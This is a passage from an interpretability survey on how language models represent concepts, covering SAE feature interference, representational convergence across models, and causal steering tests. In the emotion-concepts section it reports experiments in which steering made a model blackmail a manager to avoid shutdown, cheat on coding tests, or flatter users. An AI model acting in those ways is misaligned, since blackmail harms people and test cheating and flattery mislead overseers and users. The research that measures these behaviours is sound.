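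When the researchers steered two features at once, the total effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. They call such features disjoint, meaning that the features act on different parts of the activation and do not interfere with each other's effects. Yet disjoint features can still affect each other's concepts. Suppose that one feature has the direction (1, 0) and another (0, 1), and that later layers calculate two scores from an activation (a, b):

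- sentiment = a
- tense = 0.5a + b

Adding 2 to the first feature raises sentiment by 2 and tense by 1. Adding 2 to the second raises only tense, by 2. Adding 2 to both raises tense by 3, so the effects add exactly. The features are also at right angles, but the first still changes tense along with sentiment. As with gender and French, changing sentiment alone requires a different steering vector, here (1, −0.5).

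### When overlapping directions interfere

If right angles do not guarantee separate effects, overlapping directions do not guarantee interference either. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, point out that an overlap has no effect on an SAE's reconstruction if the two features are never active together. Their September 2026 paper measures the interference between features i and j as

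Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ × πᵢⱼ × Mᵢⱼ

where ρ is the cosine similarity of the features' directions, π is how often they are active together, and M is the average product of their strengths when they are. Take two pairs that both have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If one pair is active together on 10 percent of tokens with M = 1, and the other on 0.1 percent with M = 100, both have an interference of 0.05. The first pair interacts weakly but often, the second strongly but rarely.

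Interference is constructive if it makes the combined vector longer and destructive if it makes it shorter. In the triangle of rock, paper and scissors, the dot product of any two different directions is −½. If rock and paper are both active at strength 1, the squared length of their sum is 1 + 1 + 2(−½) = 1, compared with 2 if they were at right angles. This interference is destructive, but "destructive" describes only the effect on the vector's length. Costa and Tolooshams stress that their measure does not show whether features are meaningful or affect the model's behaviour.

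One study trained several types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on one layer of Pythia 160M. In the most constrained type, where the encoder and decoder share the same directions, training moved the directions of features that were often active together closer to perpendicular. Overlap across the whole dictionary rose meanwhile, because features that were rarely active together could overlap harmlessly. When the encoder had its own directions, many features that were active together pointed partly the same way. Interactions between features then made up about 40 to 50 percent of the reconstruction's average squared length, counting constructive and destructive ones together.

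All these SAEs learned from the same model's activations, so the difference comes from their design. Two concepts that often occur together might have features at right angles in one SAE and overlapping features in another. The angle between the features is therefore weak evidence about whether the model represents the concepts separately.

### Frequency in the training data

Things that often appear together in training text can also become easier to relate without merging into one concept. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as the one between a country and its capital. They tested whether a single linear map could replace most of the model's computation for a relation:

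o ≈ W s + b

For "France", s is the activation for the country at a middle layer, and o is the final activation from which the model produces "Paris". The researchers estimated the map's parameters, W and b, from eight examples of each relation. They then used the map to choose edits to s intended to make the model give a different answer, such as "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for the instrument that Miles Davis plays. The share of edits that worked measures how linear the relation is.

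They compared these scores with the number of times the two terms appeared together in the training data. In the Allen Institute's OLMo models, the scores had a correlation of 0.82 with this number, higher than with the frequency of either term alone. Relations were almost perfectly linear once their pairs had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo 1B. It made no difference whether a model reached that number early or late in training.

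Lee and colleagues' contrast between capitals and chief executives is therefore one of degree. Of five relations that Merullo and colleagues highlight, a country and its largest city came first, and a company and its chief executive came fourth. A star and its constellation came last, and their names appeared together only about 21 times on average. OLMo 7B still answered 84 percent of the questions about constellations correctly, but only 44 percent of the edits worked. A model can therefore answer most questions about a relation correctly without using one linear rule for all the pairs.

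The study does not establish that frequency causes linearity, because retraining the models on altered data was too expensive for the researchers. The association was also weaker for everyday relations, such as a fruit and the colour of its skin, with a correlation of 0.42. Merullo and colleagues caution that, for these relations, counting how often two words occur together measures less accurately how often a text expresses the relation.

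Unrelated properties of the words can also hide a regular relation. Li and colleagues expected the step from Austria to Vienna to be parallel to the step from Switzerland to Bern, but in an early layer of Gemma it was not. One of the main directions in that layer corresponded to word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words. The researchers then used examples already sorted by relation to remove such directions, and the steps lined up much better.

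France and Paris often occur together, and their two representations are linked in a regular way, but the model can still give different answers about the country and the city. Because the map connects different layers, it does not measure how much the two concepts overlap at any one layer.

### Concepts that always occur together

Concepts are hardest to separate when they apply to exactly the same things. Quine's example was creatures with a heart and creatures with kidneys. If every creature with one also has the other, the two descriptions apply to the same animals but differ in meaning. A probe trained on a list of animals could not distinguish the two properties, and every measure of co-activation would reach its maximum. Mueller and colleagues note that no method can separate two perfectly correlated concepts without further assumptions.

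Language models have an advantage here because they learn from text, where properties that always occur together in the world can seldom appear in the same sentence. Writers mention hearts when they discuss pulses and blood pressure, and kidneys when they discuss dialysis and urine. Text can also describe cases that never occur, such as an invented animal with a heart and no kidneys. Researchers could use such sentences to train a probe for each property, although the results on correlated concepts suggest that they would need more than a few of them.

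Researchers could also look for differences in what follows from each concept. If changing one part of an activation altered the model's answer about how an animal circulates its blood but not its answer about how it removes waste, that part would be closer to representing "has a heart" than "has kidneys".

Some properties must occur together even in fiction. A triangle with three equal sides must have three equal angles, so no consistent story contains one without the other. If concepts are individuated by reference alone, "equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle" express the same concept. On a role theory they can still differ, because a student may know that a triangle's sides are equal before working out that its angles are. To find that difference in a model, researchers would have to observe it partway through the inference, when it has represented the equal sides but not yet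 the equal angles. A model that had learned the theorem well might activate both representations at once, in which case researchers could not tell from its activations which came first.

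## Whether different models and people share concepts

Two language models trained separately have different activation spaces, often with different numbers of dimensions, so researchers cannot check whether both have the concept of a triangle by comparing activations entry by entry. Whether the models share the concept also depends on what concepts are. If a word's neighbours fix its meaning, as Grindrod and colleagues hold, two models share a concept only if its neighbours are the same in both. If concepts are natural units that any good learner would find, the same units should recur in models with different designs and training data. SAE features are a poor test of recurrence, because SAEs trained on the same model with different random seeds learn different sets of features. Most researchers instead compare how whole activations are arranged in each model.

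### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known claim of this kind comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks with different training data, objectives and kinds of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The title refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects on a wall. The paper compares images and texts to these shadows, and suggests that larger models recover more of the world behind them.

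"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that solved more tasks had more similar representations, while those of the weaker models varied. It also cites experiments that joined the first part of a model trained on one language to the last part of a model trained on another. Other researchers found "Rosetta neurons", single neurons that respond to the same pattern in a range of vision models and are the closest thing in this literature to natural units.

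In the main test, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia captions to language models and the matching images to vision models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the images. But the similarity reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they left open whether the shortfall from 1 was noise or a real difference.

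Huh and colleagues expect convergence because few representations work well for many tasks at once, larger models can get closer to the best solution, and networks favour simple solutions. They also prove it for an idealised case. Some models learn to tell whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together. Under mild conditions, the best representation f for this task satisfies

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c

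where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together and c is a constant. Suppose that a beach and the sea each appear in 10 percent of scenes, and both appear in 8 percent. The ratio is 0.08 / 0.01 = 8, so the dot product is log 8 plus the constant. If every scene has exactly one image and one description, these probabilities are the same for images and text, and both kinds of model should arrive at the same dot products.

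Real images and texts do not match one to one. No picture conveys the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example. Convergence also would not show that models have found the structure of reality, since models that learn from the same internet could converge only because they learned the same patterns from it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends the idea that representations align but calls the further claim about an underlying reality unmotivated.

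### Neighbours and overall arrangement

Two measures have dominated the debate, and they can give opposite answers. Suppose that two models each place six words on a line:

| | "dog" | "wolf" | "car" | "lorry" | "rose" | "tulip" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Model B | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 9 |

The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the share of each item's k nearest neighbours that two models have in common. For example, if k = 1 and the nearest neighbour of "dog" is "wolf", of "car" is "lorry" and of "rose" is "tulip" in both models, the score is 1.

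Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole arrangement. It shifts each model's activations so that their average is zero, then makes a table K of the dot products between all pairs of items. The score is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

When each activation is a single number, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two sets of positions, which is 0.26 in this example. The value is low because the animals are at one end in model A but between the vehicles and the flowers in model B. Like Laakso and Cottrell's method of correlating distances, CKA depends on how far apart things are, whereas the neighbour score does not.

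### Similarity by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that large models can look similar even if they have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of dimensions d. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles, so the tables of dot products for two unrelated models look alike, with large numbers on the diagonal and almost nothing elsewhere. For n items, the chance level of centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity between representations, grows roughly with d/n.

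The other cause is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 40-layer models give 1,600, so the deeper pair will tend to have a higher best score by chance alone.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a shuffling test:

1. Compute the score s for the real pairs of images and captions, including the choice of the best layers.
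2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, and compute the score again in the same way.
3. Repeat this many times and find the threshold t that only about 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Report (s − t) / (1 − t), or 0 if s is below t.

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20, while a perfect score stays at 1.

The chance level for neighbour overlap is much lower and does not depend on width. If the two models are unrelated, each of an item's k nearest neighbours in one model has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being among its k nearest neighbours in the other, where n is the number of items. With 10 neighbours among 1,024 items, this is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. Huh and colleagues' score of 0.16, though low, was therefore about 16 times the chance level for a single pair of layers.

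Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairings of a language model with a vision model. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no similarity after the correction, so the models had similar neighbours but not similar distances to them. They proposed the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which says that models converge on which items are near each other. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, because models with the same distances must have the same neighbours, but not the other way round. The Aristotelian claim is also close to what Grindrod and colleagues' account of meaning requires.

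The result weakens the original evidence less than it may seem to. Huh and colleagues had found only "a very weak trend" with CKA, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes, and had relied on comparing nearest neighbours instead. High CKA between two language models is also weak evidence that they have learned the same things. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured an average CKA of 0.864 between models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones, so much of the similarity may come from their common architecture.

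### Broad categories and fine distinctions

An item's nearest neighbours depend on which other items are in the set. In a set of 1,024 images, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car. In a set of a million, a vision model and a language model may have different but reasonable closest matches, such as a car photographed from the same angle for the vision model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model.

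*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this with up to 15 million images and captions. With 10 neighbours, the score for a language model and a vision model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the set grew, still far above chance, which is less than one in a million for a set of this size. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62. When the comparison used the nearest 1 percent of the set instead of 10 neighbours, the score between text and images also held steady.

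They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. Longer captions improved the match between the models at first, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Among 55 language models, recent ones with better scores on reasoning tests matched vision models less closely than the trend reported by Huh and colleagues predicted.

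Language models resemble each other much more than they resemble vision models. Koepke and colleagues took captions for images of the same kind of thing and ranked the distances between them in each of six language models from different families. The rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 across models. Two language models can therefore share fine distinctions that neither shares with a vision model. We would expect this if concepts were natural units, but also if the models had merely learned from much the same text.

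### Structure, distance and the choice of layers

Gröger and colleagues compared a measure that is local and ignores distances with one that is global and uses them. Either difference could explain their result, as You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, pointed out in September. To separate the two, they needed a global measure that ignores distances. They chose the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n items with the smallest total length. For the six words above, the trees are:

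- Model A: dog–wolf–car–lorry–rose–tulip
- Model B: car–lorry–dog–wolf–rose–tulip

Three of the five links appear in both trees, so the overlap is 0.6.

After the shuffling correction, all 204 pairs of models had more overlap than chance would explain, and larger models generally had more. You and colleagues then gave each shared link a weight based on its rescaled length D in the two models:

w = exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ)

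A smaller τ penalizes differences in link length more heavily. With τ = 0.1, a link that is 10 percent longer in one model gets a weight of only 0.39. At that setting, the neighbour score fell to 39 percent of its unweighted value and the tree score to 35 percent. Part of this fall is automatic, because any mismatch lowers the weight. More informatively, the advantage of larger models also shrank at both scales as τ decreased. You et al. conclude that models converge on which items are linked, locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

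Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied in October that the tree reflects less global structure than it seems to. It always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, so tree overlap partly repeats neighbour overlap. All three shared links in the six-word example join nearest neighbours, as did about 88 percent of the shared links in real vision and language models. The remaining links overlapped more than chance would explain, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap grows with model size.

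They also found a problem with the correction that had weakened the trend in CKA. The chance level of CKA differs between layers, because it depends on how many dimensions a layer's activations effectively use. If researchers choose the best layers first and correct afterwards, the threshold tends to follow the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the ones that match best. These made-up numbers show how this can reverse a trend:

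| | Best score | Chance level at the best layers | Highest chance level at any layers | Corrected with the first level | Corrected with the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Larger model | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.13 |

Similarly, in Meta's first LLaMA models, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia models, it changed only from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families they tested. Two of the families had only three sizes each, too few to establish a trend. Global convergence is therefore still an open question.

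The trend in neighbours is not entirely reliable either. With another common way of normalising the activations, both the CKA and neighbour trends reversed at the middle layer of the BLOOMZ family. Shi and colleagues also attribute at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found to the use of a larger set, where an item's 10 nearest neighbours lie closer to it and the comparison is therefore finer. In their own test, the neighbour score between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the set grew from 256 to 16,384 images. The score between copies of Pythia trained from different random seeds hardly changed.

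Training methods can also determine whether a representation recurs. Shi and colleagues trained linear autoencoders, simple networks whose last layer can compensate for any invertible change to the representation, such as a stretched axis. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs of runs met the study's standards for matching neighbours or distances, however large the finite training sample. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the runs matched reliably once they had about 4,000 examples. A representation that recurs in every model may therefore do so because engineers use the same training methods, not because it reflects a natural division in the world.

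### Comparing models with people

A representation could also recur in every model without matching anything in human thought. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) therefore treats whether models converge on a representation as independent of whether humans can interpret it.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used a reverse dictionary to compare models with people. They showed a model example descriptions, each paired with the word it defines, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", and recorded the activation from which the model produced "moon". Llama 3 70B gave the right word 80 percent of the time after one example and 89 percent after 24.

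The researchers then calculated how similar each concept was to every other. The pattern of similarities after 120 examples correlated at 0.80 with the pattern after one example and at 0.97 with the pattern after 24. Once the model had enough examples, it made little difference which other concepts the prompt contained. Among 67 models, those that did better on the task had more similar patterns.

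These similarities also matched human judgments fairly well. On a standard list of 999 word pairs, their correlation with people's ratings was 0.78, compared with 0.46 for static word vectors. When people picked the odd one out from pictures of three objects, the model's similarities predicted their choice 52 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for static vectors and 33 percent for guessing. However, as in Cárdenas Piepereit's experiment, the activation may partly reflect the next word.

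Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, found that models match human categories better than they match the structure within those categories. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, from 1970s psychology experiments. They grouped each model's vectors for the items into as many clusters as there were human categories, then scored the agreement from 0 (chance) to 1 (identical). More than 40 models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT, though far smaller than most of the others, reached 0.60, and static word vectors did about as well as modern models.

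People also consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. If models' representations reflected this, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. Shani and colleagues found that, for most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. This is compatible with the reverse dictionary results, because Xu and colleagues compared objects with each other in context, while Shani and colleagues compared objects with the name of their category, mainly using the vectors at the model's input. A model could place robins and penguins sensibly among other animals without placing robins closer to the word "bird".

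Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress information more than people do. They score a set of categories C for items X by

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance from an item to the centre of its category)

The first term is the number of bits of information that the category gives about the item. Dividing eight items into two equal categories takes 1 bit. Dividing them into four equal categories takes 2 bits but usually brings the items closer to their categories' centres. A lower L means a better balance. The models' clusters always had a lower L than the human categories. The researchers take this as a sign that people give up some efficiency to keep richer distinctions.

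However, the comparison favours the models, because the researchers made the clusters with k-means, an algorithm that minimises the average squared distance in the second term. Nobody chose the human categories to minimise distances in a model's activation space, so they would probably score worse even if people and models organised concepts in the same way.

All these comparisons treat people as if they shared one set of concepts. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* examines how far they do. In 2026, 125 people wrote short definitions of nine things, including a plant, a jacket and chess, and a language model turned each definition into a vector. The study measures how shared a concept is by

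sharedness = 1 − (1 − average cosine similarity) / 2

The similarity score for different people's definitions of the same word ranged from 0.79 for "plant" to 0.85 for "jacket", or average cosine similarities of about 0.57 and 0.69. Definitions of a rose and definitions of a flower had an average cosine similarity of 0.60. So two people's definitions of a plant were, on average, slightly less alike than a definition of a rose and a definition of a flower.

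Between 65 and 73 percent of the variation in distances between people came from some people being consistently further from everyone else. Those people may have unusual concepts or may just write in an unusual way. The participants also chose which of two examples better fitted their understanding of each concept. A person's own definition predicted their choice 63.0 percent of the time, and another person's definition predicted it 60.6 percent of the time, so the definitions held little information specific to their writers.

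The study distinguishes a public concept from a person's private conception of it, following the philosopher Tyler Burge. Two gardeners with different conceptions of what a plant is can still disagree about whether a mushroom is one, because they are using the same public concept. If people can share a concept in this sense, a model does not need exactly the same representation as any person to share it.

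### Whether shared neighbours are enough

Similar neighbours are evidence that two models share a concept, but they do not prove it. In the six-word example, swapping "dog" and "wolf" in one model would leave every nearest neighbour unchanged, so the score with k = 1 would not change either. Adding words such as "kennel" and "forest" would probably reveal the swap, but the result would then depend on which words and how many neighbours researchers choose.

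Landau and Keren object that even complete overlap would not settle what the representations are about. They add that if structural similarity alone settled this, larger models might seem to share more concepts merely because they have more opportunities for accidental matches. They suggest that a stronger version of the Platonic hypothesis would have to account for how models use their representations in a task.

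*Convergence Without Understanding* found that similar representations of a problem did not lead to similar reasoning about it. In models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, representations were most similar across models on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed, and in the layers before they settled on an answer.

It is also unclear whether two models need the same neighbours to share a concept. If one learned only English and the other only French, "sheep" and "mouton" would probably have different neighbours, since "mouton", unlike "sheep", also names the meat. The models could still share the concept if we individuate concepts by what they refer to.

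## Whether the model uses the representation as the concept

A model could arrange Texas among the other American states as people do and still never use that representation to answer a question. A feature can be active on text about a concept, and altering it can change the model's output. It can also play the concept's role in inference. A "Texas" feature would play that role if it led to "Austin" when the question is about the state's capital and to "Houston" when the question is about its largest city.

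A research note that Anthropic published in May 2026 describes a feature that was active but had no effect on a model's answer. The model was asked for the colour of grass and answered "Green". Two of its features were active on the same token of the prompt, responded to text about green, and made words for green more likely. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other did not change the answer.

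The other feature connected mainly to features for hex codes, which web pages use to specify colours. When the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green, suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. A feature that has no effect on the answer to one question can therefore still affect the answer to another.

### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known attempt to trace a concept's role in an inference comes from Lindsey and colleagues. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model might have worked out the state first, or it might have memorised a link between the two cities. The researchers traced which features contributed to the answer and grouped those with related meanings by hand. They found these steps:

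1. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model name a capital.
3. The "Texas" features and the features for naming a capital together activate features for saying "Austin".

The researchers then tested these steps in the model itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital and left "Texas" almost unchanged. When the researchers directly suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

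The most telling test in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" replaced the model's "Texas" features with "California" features, which were identified by running the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When the researchers suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce that answer, so the model must be able to use the state represented at this intermediate step to find its capital. Replacing Texas with something other than a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention, which suggests that the later steps are suited to states in particular.

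The "Texas" features therefore do part of what the concept of Texas should do. It is less clear how much the model normally relies on them, because the researchers also found a shortcut to "Austin" that works alongside the two-step route. The experiment also covers only one relation. Someone with the concept of Texas can infer that Dallas is in the United States or that its residents help elect the governor of Texas, and the same features may or may not support those inferences.

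The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. Some of the agreement between their tests and the traced steps was guaranteed, because they held activations fixed up to a chosen layer. They therefore give most weight to changes in the final answer.

### The gap between activation and effect

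Removing an SAE feature from an activation always subtracts the same direction, scaled by the feature's strength. The effect on the output can still vary, because later layers combine that change with everything else in the text. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee et al., 2026) measured this variation by removing each feature from up to 64 contexts in Gemma 2 2B and comparing the resulting changes in the scores of all possible next tokens.

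They distinguish "value-like" features, which carry fairly fixed information such as a city's country, from "pointer-like" features, which support an operation such as copying an earlier word. For the value-like features with enough data, these were the results:

| Type of SAE | Features | Effects along one consistent direction | Effects along a few directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a sparsity penalty | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 (14%) |
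| Keeping the k largest entries | 1,167 | 14 | 424 (36%) |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 (30%) |

Most of the remaining features had scattered effects or effects that fitted none of the patterns. The effects of the pointer-like features were even more scattered, with a consistent direction in only 3 of 239 cases. But the model needed some of them for one task, in which the prompt paired sets of trigger words with labels and the model had to label a new list of words. Removing nine of them together cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent, while removing nine other features of similar activity left it at 93.6 percent on average.

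This is a problem for anyone who wants to steer with a single feature, but it is weaker evidence against features representing concepts. Suppose that removing a "France" feature lowers the score of "Paris" in a question about capitals and the score of "French" in a question about languages. If we write these changes as (−1, 0) and (0, −1), their cosine similarity is 0. Removing a feature that only made the model say "Paris" would lower the same score every time, giving a similarity of 1. We would expect such consistent effects from a feature for a word. A concept's effects should vary with context in ways that follow from its meaning, and Hoang and colleagues did not test whether the effects they measured did so.

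Labels are a poor guide to effects partly because a feature has two sides. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, examine them separately, using only the weights of the SAE and the model. A feature's direction in the encoder determines what activates it, and its direction in the decoder determines what it adds to the activation. To find the words on each side, they calculate

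- input score of a word = encoder direction · the word's embedding
- output score of a word = decoder direction · the word's output vector

with some rescaling for the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, features in early layers mostly matched words on the input side, and features in late layers matched words on the output side. A label based on the texts that activate a feature describes only its input.

Liu and Deng found that about a quarter of features in two Gemma models promoted a coherent set of words, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled", though that share depends on cut-offs they chose after inspecting examples. Other features affected which tokens the next layer's attention drew information from. Some concentrated a token's attention on a few targets, and removing one of these changed the attention pattern more than removing a comparable feature did, by a median factor of at least 43. Others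 made later tokens attend more to a given token, with a median factor of at least 9. Features that direct attention in these ways can be important to the computation without representing anything a person would call a concept.

Knowing what a feature connects to helps somewhat in predicting its effects. In the May 2026 note, Anthropic's researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most. Showing it the features that each one influences improved the score to 0.381, and also showing it the words each one promotes improved the score to 0.355. With only ten groups, the exact figures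 mean little, but activating texts alone clearly predicted effects poorly.

### Comparing ways to steer

The same problem affects comparisons between steering methods. The steering benchmark *AxBench* (2025) found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut this. They selected and labelled the features with a supervised method, and SAEs then came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters. The *AxBench* result may therefore be due as much to the choice of features as to the features themselves.

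The rebuttal has a cost, because a supervised method gives up some of the advantage of finding features without choosing the concepts in advance.

A high steering score is also limited evidence that a feature works as a concept. *AxBench* includes a prompt for a response related to a given concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". Mentioning a subject is much easier than drawing the right conclusions about it. A feature that made a model mention Texas in every sentence could do well by this standard without helping the model name the state's capital.

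### Emotion concepts

Emotions offer a broader test, because the concept of an emotion includes what people tend to do when they feel it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. The researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the main directions in which activations varied on neutral text.

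The resulting vectors were arranged much as psychologists arrange human emotions. The direction of greatest variation ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and another ran from calm to intense ones. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the vectors' positions along these directions correlated with the human ratings at 0.81 for pleasantness and 0.66 for intensity. Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this surprising, because simple word vectors might have a similar structure.

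The vectors' response to a change in one number is better evidence that they track meaning. The "terrified" vector was more active in later layers when a user reported taking 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol than when the user reported taking 1,000, although the user claimed to feel great in both cases.

The researchers then added the vectors to the model's activations. A steering strength of 0.05 means the added vector is 5 percent as long as the average activation.

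| Behaviour | Steering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 0.05 towards "desperate" | 72% of trials |
| Blackmail | 0.05 away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Blackmail | 0.05 away from "calm" | 66% |
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.1 towards "desperate" | about 70% |
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.1 away from "desperate" | about 5% |

In the blackmail scenario, an AI assistant learns from emails that a manager plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In the coding tasks, cheating meant passing the tests without solving the problem. Steering towards "desperate" could increase cheating without any sign of emotion in the text. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more inclined to flatter and agree with users, while steering away from them made it harsher.

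The effects were more specific than a general shift towards good or bad moods. The "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail. A small amount of the "angry" vector increased it, but at a strength of 0.1 the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which left it with no secret to threaten to reveal. This resembles the difference between a calculating person and a furious one, so the vectors seem to carry some of what distinguishes each emotion from the others.

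It is less certain that each vector is a single concept. A person can understand desperation without acting desperately. In the May 2026 note, only one of several "desperation" features made Claude Haiku 4.5 attempt blackmail, and the others led to features for discussing desperation. Sofroniew and colleagues derived their desperation vector from stories about desperate characters, so it could combine the idea of desperation with a tendency to act on it. They also found no vector that tracked a character's emotion throughout a conversation. The vectors they found were active where an emotion was relevant to the current text. They do not take these vectors as evidence that the model feels anything.

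### Representations that a model can report and reason with

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers looked directly for representations that a model can use in many ways. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, borrows its central idea from a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Anthropic's shorter introduction, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), contrasts this consciously accessible activity with the brain's unconscious control of posture and breathing. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

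The researchers' tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. For a given layer, they estimate how a small change in the activation h would change the final vectors at that token and later ones, and average the result over 1,000 texts. This gives a matrix J. Apart from some rescaling, the score of a word y is

score(y) = γ(y)·(J h)

where γ(y) is the word's output vector. A high score means that the activation tends to make the model say the word at some point, even if it is not about to do so. On "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens gave "spider" a high score in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained that word.

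To test whether the model used this step, the researchers wrote the activation as

h = a × spider + b × ant + the rest

and exchanged a and b. The answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in Haiku 4.5. A sceptic could suspect that the "ant" direction simply contains some of the answer "6". But swapping the middle step worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model represents the animal before it works out the number of legs.

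The researchers also made the same swap in several inferences, which was the main test missing from the Dallas experiment. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. However, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded across countries, months, animals and numbers. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, perhaps because the model handles small numbers differently. The lens also has directions only for single-token words.

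A small part of each representation had more effect on the model's answers than the rest. For 90 questions, the researchers estimated a vector for the middle step without using the lens, then split it into a part made of at most 25 word directions and a remainder. The word directions accounted for only about 10 to 15 percent of the vector's variance, but swapping them gave the intended answer 61 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the remainder. Overall similarity can therefore be a poor guide to whether a model uses two vectors as the same concept. Two vectors of equal length that share 90 percent of their squared length and are at right angles in the rest have a cosine similarity of 0.9, but a model could still give different answers for them.

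Another experiment shows that one concept can be present and still play no part in a task. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it processed the question:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
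| Detect a French sentence in the passage | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the lens in all four tasks, but the model relied on it only to report the language and reason about it. The model must have used other information to write Spanish and to notice French. Under a role theory of concepts, the swapped direction is a better candidate for the concept of Spanish than this other information, because it supports inferences about the language. If so, a model can use a language fluently without using its concept of that language.

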